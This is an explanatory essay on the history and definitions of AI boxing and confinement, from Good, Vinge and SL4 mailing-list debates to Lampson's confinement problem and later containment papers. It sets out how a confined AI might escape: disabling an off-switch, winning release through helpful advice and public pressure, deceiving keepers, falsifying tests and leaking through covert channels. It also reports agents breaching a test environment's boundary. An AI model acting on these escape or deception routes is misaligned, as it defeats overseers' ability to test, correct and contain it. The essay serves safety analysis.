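# AI jails and AI boxes: what it means to confine an AI during its development

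## Why confine an AI while it is being built

An AI jail, later and more commonly called an AI box, is a closed environment in which developers would build and run an AI system before they know whether it is safe. Most writing on the idea is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all of them. "Confinement" is the neutral word for restricting what an AI can affect or learn. Some writers use "containment" or "sandboxing" instead, though not always with the same meaning.

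Under the proposal, developers build the AI inside an environment that limits its contact with the outside world. They study it there by giving it problems and watching what it does. Then they decide whether to release it, keep it confined or destroy it.

The idea of confining an AI predates the term "AI jail". In a mailing-list exchange of December 1998, Brown (1998) argued that nobody could contain a superintelligence, because he could not think of an operating system that had never had a serious security flaw, and a superintelligence would need faster machines running far more complex programs. Atkins (1998) replied by imagining a large company that builds an AI to beat its competitors. The company keeps the AI in a physically secure room, with no link to the Internet or any other computer, and sets strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. Atkins thought this should hold, barring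 "wild physics discoveries". But the company has to get something out of the room to beat its competitors, if only advice, so even this design has an opening.

### The intelligence explosion and the seed AI

Developers find many of the faults in ordinary software by running it, and then they fix them. The argument for confining an advanced AI during this process is that its abilities might grow very quickly and it might have reasons to obstruct the fixes.

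The first claim goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1962) suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science at that point.

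I. J. Good made the argument more precise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

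Good's essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he attached a condition to his remark about the last invention, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The version of the passage on organism.earth, a website that collects quotations, stops just before this condition, the part most relevant to confinement. The site also includes his forecast that such a machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

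The argument gives a reason to expect a first improvement, but it doesn't show how fast later ones would follow, since each might be harder to find than the last. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) distinguish two cases. In a soft takeoff, ability rises gradually, and developers can learn about the system by experiment. In a hard takeoff, ability rises very rapidly after some critical point, perhaps because the AI has become as good at AI research as its makers. Experts disagree considerably about which to expect. The answer matters when planning confinement, because after a hard takeoff the confinement would have to hold a system much more capable than the one developers designed it for.

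Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned Good's argument into a plan for building an AI. In a message to the Extropians mailing list, archived under November 1999, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can create "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology. *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that the program would probably start with minimal intelligence and pass the human level only after many rounds.

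A seed AI does much of its own design work by running, whereas engineers finish designing an ordinary program before they run it. The developers of a seed AI would therefore have to confine it during construction if they were to confine it at all.

### Why almost any goal gives an AI reasons to resist

Fast growth would be less alarming if the system let its makers correct it, but the second claim is that by default it would not. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

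Omohundro's main example, from a conference talk, is a robot that plays chess. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), starts from a deliberately minimal definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Suppose the robot's only goal is to win games. It will win another 1,000 if it keeps running, but there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off before it wins any of them. (These numbers are an illustration and not Omohundro's.) Its expected total is 900 wins. Disabling the switch raises that to 1,000, so the robot has a reason to disable it even without a fear of death or an instruction to survive.

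Space, time, energy and matter also help with nearly every goal, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire more of them. If it has no other values, it has no reason to avoid harming others in the process. An AI also has a reason to protect its goals. If an AI that loves books lets someone give it the goal of burning them, it will later act against what it values now. Omohundro allowed for three unusual exceptions, such as a system that changes its own goals to make a threat of retaliation credible, but he thought that systems would otherwise preserve their goals. This would make it harder for developers to correct a mistake in those goals later.

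Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that a real system would calculate like this. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its value to the agent. According to the theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising this sum can lose resources for nothing. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps travelling between the three cities, paying for every trip. The theorem describes how a consistent agent behaves, but it does not show that the systems people build will become consistent. Omohundro argued that self-improvement would make them so, because a system that can inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove its own inconsistencies. His argument is therefore much stronger for a seed AI than for a program that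 cannot change itself.

Several writers have rejected the conclusion. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quotes two of them. Brian Clegg doubted that anyone had thought hard enough about pulling the plug, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". Kevin Kelly expected engineers to go on modifying AIs that displeased them, and thought it unlikely that an AI would reprogram itself to lock them out. Both objections have some force against a weak system, but against a strong one they come close to assuming that people would know in time to shut it down, which is the point in dispute. A better reply starts from Omohundro's qualification that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his collaborators showed that a machine can have a reason to accept being switched off if it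 is uncertain what its user wants and treats the user as the better judge of that. So the drives are a default that designers may be able to remove, though they can't assume that their first attempt has worked.

The drives also explain why developers would want to confine an AI even during a test. Babcock and colleagues wrote that an unsafe AGI would have a motive to falsify the tests and interfere with the monitoring to convince researchers it was safe. They defined containment as the barriers that prevent this. They did not think unplugging the network cable was enough, because an AGI on a disconnected machine can still corrupt the experiment. They added that even if the drives thesis is false, it remains useful as a rough upper bound on how hard the problem could be.

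Omohundro started from the same premises but preferred to work on an AI's goals rather than on confining it. He said that an AI with a reason to modify itself would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, and he called trying to stop such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task". He was talking about holding back a powerful system indefinitely, and Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is no long-term solution. They want it while developers are still testing and correcting the system.

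### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave later writers names for these two approaches. He treated the matter as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ and who knows things the principal does not. According to John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom saw two such problems in an AI project. The first is familiar: the sponsors have to get the engineers to do what the sponsors want. The second, the "control problem", is that the engineers have to get the AI to do what the engineers want.

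Capability control tries to prevent bad outcomes by restricting what the AI can do. Motivation selection, in the wording of the EA Forum, restricts "what the AI wants to do". Confinement belongs to capability control, where Bostrom listed it under the name of boxing, next to three other methods:

- incentives, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals;
- stunting, which gives it slow hardware, little memory or little data;
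- tripwires, which shut the project down if the AI attempts something forbidden or shows an unexpected ability.

Some approaches focus on an AI's motivation. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a long design study for an AI with benevolent goals, which Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI. In value learning, another such approach, programmers build an AI to learn what people value and to further it.

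The division between the two families is imperfect. Danaher found that incentives overlapped with motivation selection, and boxing fits a little awkwardly under "capability", because an AI in a box may be exactly as clever as the same AI outside it. *Option control*, a later essay, handles this better by treating an agent's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment, each of which can be controlled separately. In that scheme, confinement acts mainly on the environment, while stunting acts on the AI.

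Bostrom held that either kind of control has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it might be impossible to constrain. An AI also has to interact with the world to be of any use, so boxing limits its usefulness. *Superintelligence 13* raises the further worry that boxing only delays the problem, because a less careful group may finish an unboxed AI while a careful group keeps its own in a box. The guide then partly withdraws this objection, because a confined AI might do enough useful work to help its keepers reach a more stable position.

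### The parts of a confinement

Any confinement has four parts: the system held inside, the boundary around it, the channels that cross the boundary, and whoever runs the confinement. People who agree on these parts can still have quite different arrangements in mind.

| Part | Narrow reading | Wider reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System held | The program now running | Its copies, its later versions and any other program it writes |
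| Boundary | A wall around the hardware | A limit on the information that may pass, or a rule about permitted effects |
| Channels | The links that the keepers built | Every path by which information or influence can cross, including those nobody noticed |
| Keepers | The person who talks to the AI | Everyone who can release it, and the organisation that employs them |

On the narrow reading of Atkins's secure room, the system is a program, the boundary is the wall of the room, and there are no channels, because Atkins allowed no connection to other computers. On the wider reading, the staff are a channel, because they read what the AI produces and then go home. The company is also a keeper, and it built the AI in order to act on the AI's advice. Bostrom considered a much tighter arrangement, in which the AI receives text and can answer only "yes" or "no". He was sceptical even of this, because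 the AI could still manipulate the people who read its answers.

### The SL4 mailing list and the present question

Much of the early argument about AI jails took place on SL4, an email discussion list named for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find ideas about the future. SL4 seems to have grown out of the older Extropians list, and the two shared some writers. In April 2001, an Extropians subscriber posting as Arctic Fox (2001) pointed readers to SL4's recent discussions of an open-source seed AI and of how the public would react to the Singularity, the expected moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

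Yudkowsky was a central figure on the SL4 list, and his employer, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carl Feynman, Jimmy Wales and Aaron McBride wrote in the jail thread of June 2001. The list also had dissenters. Hibbard (2006) disputed Yudkowsky's claim that training an AI by supervised learning and reinforcement runs into a general problem, and copied his message to three neighbouring lists. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, an announcement from early 2002, Yudkowsky noted that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". This preference suited people who had already accepted Good's argument, but was less helpful to anyone who wanted to know exactly what a jail was.

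Developers now face the question in their daily work. AI agents, models that use software tools over many steps, can spend days on a task inside a test environment. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reported on an OpenAI evaluation of more than 1,200 agents, hundreds of which got past the environment's boundary. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September that the agents often built up general capabilities because these might prove useful later, which is close to what Omohundro predicted. One incident, on tasks that happened to have no legitimate solution, cannot establish that his claim holds for AI systems of any design. But the agents were ordinary products of current development, and their testers already needed to know what the boundary was supposed to keep in.

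## What the early debaters meant by an AI jail

Eight years before the jail thread on SL4, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confining a superhuman intelligence was "intrinsically impractical". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such an intelligence within thirty years.

Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was close and that it threatened people's position in the world. But Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or with rules, and then examine their output and use it safely. Vinge described this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

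In this exchange, a jail is a place where the AI works. The AI stays inside, people take away its results, and nobody plans to release it. Vinge also used "confinement" more broadly, to include rules built into the AI's mind, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Those rules would count as a way of shaping what an AI wants in Bostrom's later scheme.

### A fast mind held by slow keepers

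Vinge's case against physical confinement is a short thought experiment. Imagine that you are shut in your house, with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over a period of years, by your own clock, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". The argument needs five premises, and Vinge left some of them unstated:

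- The prisoner thinks much faster than its keepers.
- The prisoner can send them advice.
- The keepers act on at least some of it.
- They can't tell harmless advice from advice that would free the prisoner.
- The prisoner wants to leave.

If the imprisoned AI thinks a million times faster than its keepers, a year for the AI is about 32 seconds for them. A keeper who takes ten seconds to read a line gives the AI almost four months to prepare the next one.

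But the delay also works against the prisoner, which can learn about its keepers only as fast as they type. A keeper who sends ten lines a day gives the prisoner ten lines of evidence for every 2,700 years it spends thinking, and extra time to think doesn't replace facts it has never received.

Vinge doubted that speed alone could make a mind profoundly superhuman. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living", run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind, which he thought hard to describe. The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman, which makes the argument easier to accept because it requires only human cunning and a great deal of time. The keepers also have an obvious countermeasure.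 They could run the machine more slowly, though they would then lose much of what made it worth building.

Vinge's argument depends mostly on its premises about advice. Speed doesn't help a prisoner whose keepers never act on what it tells them. Some kinds of output are also easier to check than others. Mathematicians can verify a proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it, but they could hardly do the same for a business plan. Vinge didn't give an example of advice that would free the prisoner, or argue that every useful channel must allow such advice. His thought experiment makes it plausible that a clever prisoner would find a way past careless or hurried keepers, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

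He also assumed that the prisoner would want to get out, which is natural when readers are imagining themselves confined to the house. Fifteen years later, Omohundro's account of AI drives gave a reason to think that a machine would want to get out too.

Vinge objected that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would produce a device clearly less able than the unrestricted versions, so people competing with one another would favour the dangerous ones. This would be true even if the rules worked perfectly. The objection applies equally to a physical jail, which also makes an AI less useful and so gives its keepers a motive to loosen it even when it is working.

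Vinge also expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters. If he was right, developers who wait for signs of danger before confining an AI will act too late.

### Wales's visitor and Feynman's reply

The SL4 thread of June 2001 had the subject line "Effective(?) AI Jail". On 15 June, Carl Feynman replied to a message from Jimmy Wales, quoting only a few lines of it, with cuts. The following account of Wales's position is based on those lines.

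Wales supposed that a superintelligence was already in a box. Yudkowsky had done his best to make it Friendly, but nobody could be sure he had made no mistake. Wales would go into the box for 30 minutes, and he stressed that he would have no key. He would type to the AI there, and he threatened to put "all 11 rounds" through its processor.

Wales's design separates two powers that later discussions often gave to the same person. The visitor can talk to the AI and destroy it, but he can't release it. If the AI thought a million times faster than a human, the ratio Vinge used, half an hour would give it 57 years to work on him. The design doesn't depend on the visitor resisting for that long, because he would still be locked in the room even if the AI won him over completely. The worst he could do there on his own authority would be to shoot an AI that was in fact Friendly.

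Feynman agreed that this would be easy if the keepers never meant to let the AI out. But he thought Wales had overlooked another requirement of an effective jail, that "we have to be able to let it out". He then asked when the keepers should do so.

Feynman meant a temporary jail, where keepers hold the AI until they judge it safe to release. He took Wales to mean a permanent one. The lines he quoted from Wales don't quite settle that. The box has a key, so somebody can open it, and keepers who wonder whether an AI is Friendly presumably hope to find out. But the lines give no rule for opening the box, and all of Wales's precautions are about keeping it shut. Feynman's reading fairly describes what those precautions achieve, though Wales may have wanted more from them.

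Feynman made his case with a story. Visitors go in one at a time, as Wales would have:

| What the visitor brings out | What the visitor then asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Stock tips that make him a billionaire | Let the AI run a mutual fund, for a payment of five billion dollars |
| Advice that reconciles her with her husband | Let it counsel other couples by telephone |
| A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem | Let him correspond with it about further theorems |
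| Spiritual insights that start a mass movement | Let it counsel his followers, who will hold a vigil on the lawn until it can |
| The formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia | Give it a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and patients |

The AI is always very nice and never asks to leave. Feynman then asked what the keepers would do. Even if they held firm, he doubted that their board of directors would, or the government, or the crowd outside, or a system administrator who had walked off with a backup tape. So the AI gets out, and soon it has billions of dollars, a worldwide reputation, thousands of people who trust it and an organised following. All is well if it stays nice, but nobody can do anything about it if it doesn't.

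He concluded that people should build the AI to be Friendly in the first place, rather than build it carelessly and rely on a jail. In his view, "no jail can hold an SI [superintelligence] for long" if people outside really want to talk to it. He thought an AI might also be able to control people's minds, but he left this out because others disputed it and his example was stronger without it.

Parts of the story had already appeared on the Extropians list. In December 1998 Brown imagined the AI acting as its own lawyer, or presenting itself as "poor, helpless, exploited" in a publicity campaign run through reporters. In October 2000 a subscriber who signed himself Dan wrote that he could hardly imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up permanently while it begged for a little access, "just a web browser". In both scenarios the AI campaigns for its freedom, which gives its keepers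 a warning that Feynman's keepers don't get.

His story also shows why the visits teach the keepers so little. A Friendly AI would help its visitors because it cared about them, but a patient hostile AI would also help them, in order to get out. Suppose, for illustration, that the keepers begin by thinking the two equally likely, and that there is a 95 per cent chance a hostile AI would be patient enough to behave well. After five good visits, the chance that the AI is Friendly has risen from 50 per cent to only about 51. Five visits provide no more evidence than one, because a single decision to be patient would produce good behaviour in all of them. Over the same period, public demand for the AI's release has grown from nothing into a mass movement.

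Feynman moved quickly from the demands to "so you let it loose". The mathematician only wants to exchange letters, and the keepers could allow that while refusing the pharmacologist his laboratory. Institutions also often refuse popular demands. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion begun by Byzantine Laser on a forum for players of a science-fiction game, a poster called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample. Many real prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because they have to convince a whole system, not just one jailer. This is a good point about pleading, but it is weaker against Feynman, because his AI offers what ordinary prisoners can't, and he expected the board and the government to be among those wanting it out.

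### Each argument in the other man's jail

Wales's precautions are less useful if the jail is a holding place than if it is a permanent cell. Someone has to hold the key and decide when to use it, based largely on what visitors report. Because the visitor has no key, the AI can't persuade them to open the door during the 30-minute visit, but it can still try to influence their report and therefore the later decision. The gun has a similar limit, because it only helps if the visitor sees signs of hostility, and a patient AI would show none.

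Keepers could improve on this by sending different visitors and by giving the key to someone who never talks to the AI. Byzantine Laser proposed much the same for an AI jail, where people with little or no contact with the AI would control the computers and their outside links. This would make it harder for one person the AI had persuaded to do much damage, but the person with the key would still need to know what to look for.

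Feynman's argument, however, applies to permanent confinement better than he acknowledged. He conceded that a jail is easy to keep shut if its keepers never intend to open it. But most of the pressure in his story doesn't depend on what the keepers intend. The visitors would come back with the same cure and stock tips, and the same crowd would gather on the lawn. A government could overrule permanent confinement as easily as temporary confinement, and the administrator with the backup tape would need nobody's permission. Wales's own visitor would be enough to start this if he came out with something people wanted.

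The concession is correct only for a jail that lets nothing useful out. Dan had already said that an AI with no means of communication was just "a giant space heater", which its owners might as well terminate. On the game forum, a poster called Decivre went further and said that anyone who only wants to imprison an AI can store it on a hard drive and never run it. Such a jail would probably contain the AI, but it's no use as a holding place, because the keepers would never learn anything that could justify letting the AI out.

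So Feynman's argument depends less on the keepers' plans for release than on what they let out in the meantime. Vinge's argument also depends on what they let out, but he expected the keepers to follow advice without noticing that it frees the AI, whereas Feynman expected them to release it knowingly, and the advice that led them to do so may have been entirely honest. Better inspection of the AI's output would therefore help prevent the failure Vinge expected but do almost nothing about Feynman's.

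### What Yudkowsky wrote about isolation on the same day

Yudkowsky published version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001, the same day as Feynman's message. Near the beginning, he ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution might work well for a while but would fail in the long term. He then called it "conservative" to assume that AIs "cannot be forcibly constrained".

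Yudkowsky explained what he meant by "conservative" with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers will use the bridge as expected. A cautious engineer assumes that there will be ten times as many, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted designers of Friendly AI to be cautious in the engineer's way. They should not count on anyone being able to "pull the plug" on a first version that goes wrong, so that version must reach superhuman intelligence without an unrecoverable error. They should also assume that an AI that tried to hide hostile thoughts would probably succeed. People who confined an AI and accepted this last assumption could put little trust in their own observations of it.

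None of this is evidence that a jail would fail, just as designing for fifteen-ton trucks isn't a prediction that they will come. A developer could accept all of Yudkowsky's assumptions and still build a jail, as long as the AI's good behaviour didn't depend on it. Wales's box fits this description quite well, since in his scenario Yudkowsky has already done his best and the box is there in case he made a mistake. If the box held, the programmers could correct an error that would otherwise be irreversible. Yudkowsky doubted there would be time for that, because he thought a very rapid takeoff was both the most likely outcome and the cautious one to plan for.

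He also objected to the attitude behind such proposals, which he called "adversarial" because people worried about an AI as they would about a human who might rebel. In his view, they piled up safeguards against things that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." That argument is persuasive for an AI that is already powerful and at large. Applied to a weak AI in a jail, it assumes the answer to the question in dispute, which is whether the jail can serve its purpose of holding the AI while its programmers repair it.

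Yudkowsky did not reject safeguards altogether. He argued that a Friendly AI should see the need for them as clearly as its programmers do, since a programming error or radiation could alter its goals. The programmers could explain this to the young AI and ask it to help build the safeguards, which would make confinement a shared precaution. But they would face the same difficulty as Feynman's visitors. A hostile AI that wanted their trust would also agree to help, so its agreement would not show them whether it was friendly.

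He came closest to complaining about vocabulary in a later chapter, on regulation. He wrote there that almost all existing discussion used phrases such as "restraining AIs" and "controlling AIs", and that every mandatory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable", "nontamperable" or something similar. He objected that these words encourage people to think of the AI as an opponent, but he didn't ask anyone to say which restraint they meant.

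### Bottles, laboratories and conditions for release

In July 2002, subscribers to the Extropians list argued about an AI "box". Yudkowsky was defending *AI-Box Experiments*, his announcement of games in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. He described the view he opposed as a plan to build an AI and "not let it out until it convinces us that it's Friendly". In the same message he asserted that an AI could influence the minds of the people around it, whatever physical or digital precautions they took.

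This is a holding place like Feynman's, but with a specified condition for release, which is that the AI convinces its keepers. That is a bad condition because it tests how convincing the AI is. A very persuasive hostile AI would pass, and an honest one that explained itself badly might not. The keepers of Feynman's jail could instead rely on an examination of the AI's code, for example, and ignore what it tells them about itself. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against people who would let the AI argue its own case, and by his account there were several.

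Colin Hales, another participant, imagined a much more closed container, which he called a bottle. Yudkowsky quoted him as saying that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out "would never be in the bottle in the first place". Hales evidently thought that an AI would need experience of the world to understand its jailer that well, and that the bottle would keep this experience out. In another message he used the same isolation as an argument against the bottle. Its keepers could give the AI a program for adding one and one, but they could not teach it anything deeper "in a sensory vacuum". He preferred to raise an AI in the open, and accepted that this would either work or kill everyone.

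Unlike most of the other debaters, who worried about what gets out of a jail, Hales paid attention to what gets in. This raises a problem for anyone who hopes to make an AI Friendly while it is confined, because an AI that knows too little about people to manipulate them may also know too little to understand what would harm them. Yudkowsky's design relied on programmers answering the AI's questions about hypothetical cases and real decisions, and those answers would teach it a good deal about the programmers.

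In a reply dated 7 July 2002, Yudkowsky mostly agreed with Hales about the bottle and mentioned two other arrangements that people would go on proposing. One was a larger box, made up of a whole sealed laboratory. The other was to train the AI with exposure to the outside world and box it afterwards, but the AI would then lack the ignorance that made Hales's bottle seem safe.

With these, the messages and essays from 1993 to 2002 contain at least ten distinct ideas of the jail:

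| Who described it | What the jail is | When it opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler, as Vinge reports him | Walls or built-in rules, with people examining and using the results | No release planned |
| Atkins, 1998 | A secure room with no link to other computers and strict procedures for staff | The company means to keep the AI as a "slave" |
| Dan, 2000 | Permanent lock and key, with the AI able to plead for access | Never, if the public can stand it |
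| Dan, 2000 | A machine with no means of communication | Never |
| Wales, 2001 | A box that an armed visitor enters without a key | No rule in the lines that Feynman quotes |
| Feynman, 2001 | A holding place for an AI that may or may not be Friendly | When the keepers judge it safe, or when outside pressure forces them |
| Opponents of Yudkowsky, 2002 | A box from which the AI can talk to its keepers | When it convinces them that it is Friendly |
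| Others, as Yudkowsky reports them, 2002 | A whole sealed laboratory | Not specified |
| Others, as Yudkowsky reports them, 2002 | A box for an AI that has already learned about the world outside | Not specified |
| Hales, 2002 | A bottle that keeps out experience of the world | Not specified |

Yudkowsky knew that people meant different things by the box, but he thought the differences would be "moot" if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans can't keep the AI in. Whether they would be moot depends on which humans are involved and what they can do. The gatekeeper in his games both talks to the AI and decides whether to release it, so a win for the AI applies directly to a jail that opens when its keepers are convinced. It doesn't apply in the same way to Wales's visitor, who can't release the AI even if persuaded, and it hardly applies to Hales's bottle, where the AI has never learned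 enough about people to start the argument.

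## How jail, sandbox, box, confinement and containment are defined

The debaters on the SL4 and Extropians mailing lists rarely defined their terms. Computer scientists had already given at least two of them, "confinement" and "jail", fairly exact meanings for ordinary programs. Later writers on AI borrowed the words and changed what they covered.

Most of the definitions differ in which of two measures they cover. The first is a metal shield that a team puts around its computer to block radio signals. The second is a law that forbids anyone to connect the computer to a network, with no change to the computer itself. Both would help cut an AI off from the outside, but most definitions clearly cover only one of them, or neither.

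### Confinement in 1973: a program that leaks

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was worried about programs that give away their users' secrets. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program, the "service", that belongs to somebody else. The service needs the customer's confidential data to do its job, but the customer doesn't want the service's owner to see that data.

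Even a service that can access only the data a customer gives it may do its job badly or pass that data to its owner. Unlike bad work, a leak usually leaves no sign that the customer could use as evidence for a claim. Lampson set bad work aside because he saw no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program. He called preventing leaks the "confinement problem". In his sense, a confined program cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

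Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program so that it could not leak information, even if confinement might stop it from working. He also described confinement as a constraint that people impose when they run a program, "not an intrinsic property" of the program. The customer therefore doesn't need to find out whether the service is honest, which is much of the idea's appeal for people confining an AI that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

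Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. If it also never calls another program, it can't leak information. Lampson thought this "total isolation" quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He relaxed it to let a confined program call other programs, as long as the customer trusts them or they are confined too.

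A service could still leak data through outputs that the owner is entitled to see, for example by encoding it in the amount of the bill. Restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 messages. To close it completely, Lampson proposed that the customer work out the bill and the service accept or refuse the job, as with purchase orders in industry. Where closing a channel is impractical, the customer can limit how much data it carries. Lampson argued that all this was possible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

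The metal shield does little to protect Lampson's customer, because most of the channels Lampson described run between programs on the same machine, and the owner may have a program running there too. The shield would help only against an owner listening from outside. The law doesn't confine the program, because the program can leak as easily as before if somebody breaks the law.

### Confinement in 2012: an AI that must not reach the outside

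Yampolskiy applied Lampson's word to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011, though later writers use the journal's publication date of January 2012). He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would study advanced AIs inside a simulated world that no information could leave. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats Chalmers's verdict that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless for the same reason that Dan's AI with no means of communication would be.

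Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as how to keep an AI in an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. He proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it.

This usage keeps much of Lampson's vocabulary, but the danger is different. Lampson's customer can safely receive anything the service sends back, because the only worry is what the service's owner learns. An AI's keeper is in the customer's position, reading whatever the AI produces, but this output can be dangerous. Vinge's prisoner gets free by sending its keepers advice. An AI could therefore satisfy Lampson's definition while persuading its keeper to let it out. Lampson set aside the problem of a service that doesn't do what it should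 for the person using it, but with AI this has become one of the main things to fear.

Yampolskiy's definition also covers information going in, which Hales wanted his bottle to stop. The definition depends on permission. Suppose the keepers authorise an hour's conversation, and the AI uses it to win over the person it is talking to. So far it has exchanged only what the keepers allowed. Whether it has broken its confinement depends on how carefully they worded the permission. That question hardly arises in Lampson's case, because the program's owner has no claim to the customer's data.

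*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) defines AI confinement as a restricted environment and reuses Lampson's rules for it. The rule that fits AI worst is the one against keeping memory between uses. A finished language model comes fairly close to meeting it if each conversation starts afresh and nobody changes the model's internal settings. A model in training does not meet it, because training carries something over from each example to the next. A seed AI would break the rule by design, because it rewrites itself.

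Under Yampolskiy's definition, the metal shield counts because it closes a possible covert channel. The law does nothing to stop a breach, but it can help define one by making a connection unauthorised.

Writers who call an AI "confined" often mean one that can still communicate. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, describes oracles as "confined AIs that can only answer questions". The journal's keywords for Yampolskiy's paper (2012) include "AI Confinement Problem", "AI-Box" and "Oracle AI". An oracle in Armstrong's sense has to communicate, which Lampson's rule of total isolation would prevent.

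### A small leak and a large harm

Lampson and Yampolskiy both define confinement in terms of information, though most people want it to protect against harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting information can fail to prevent harm when the communicating programs are AI agents. He keeps Lampson's customer, service and owner, but assumes that the service and the owner can both reason about what would be worth sending.

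If a channel carries at most *C* bits per message, then *n* messages carry at most *nC* bits. For example, if a service can leak one bit through each monthly bill, its owner can learn at most 12 bits a year from a customer's medical record, which might contain millions. If the service is an ordinary program that can't identify which facts matter, those 12 bits are probably worthless. But a service that understands the record could use a single bit to reveal whether the customer has a particular disease, and the limit on information would not prevent this.

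According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of the following is true:

- the sender isn't choosing what to send strategically;
- the sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact;
- the channel carries less than the entropy of the most damaging fact, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

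The last condition is strict. A yes-or-no fact that is true of one person in a thousand has an entropy of only about 0.01 bits, so even a one-bit channel has far too much capacity. But when the harm depends on leaking a large part of the record, ordinary limits work much as Lampson hoped.

This argument applies only when the receiver shares the sender's purpose. A single boxed AI with an honest keeper has no such receiver, so it would have to persuade or deceive the keeper. The argument applies directly to a group of AI agents that can pass messages to one another.

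### Containment as somewhere safe to test

"Containment" became a technical term for AI mainly through work on testing. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2016) expected careful research teams to test an AGI thoroughly before using it. The containment problem is how to build a container where teams can run these tests safely and get reliable results without knowing the AGI's abilities or goals. The paper describes the container as a change to the software stack, the layers of programs between the AGI and the hardware.

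Unlike Lampson's definition, this one includes a purpose, which is to test the AGI. A program that stopped working under confinement would still satisfy Lampson's definition, but an AGI that did so would make the test useless. Falsified results would also be a failure of containment, even if no information had reached the outside.

If "software stack" is taken strictly, this definition excludes a metal shield. But the paper also mentions leaks by radio, and software alone could not stop a signal from the hardware it runs on, so the strict reading is probably narrower than intended. The law is outside the definition on any reading.

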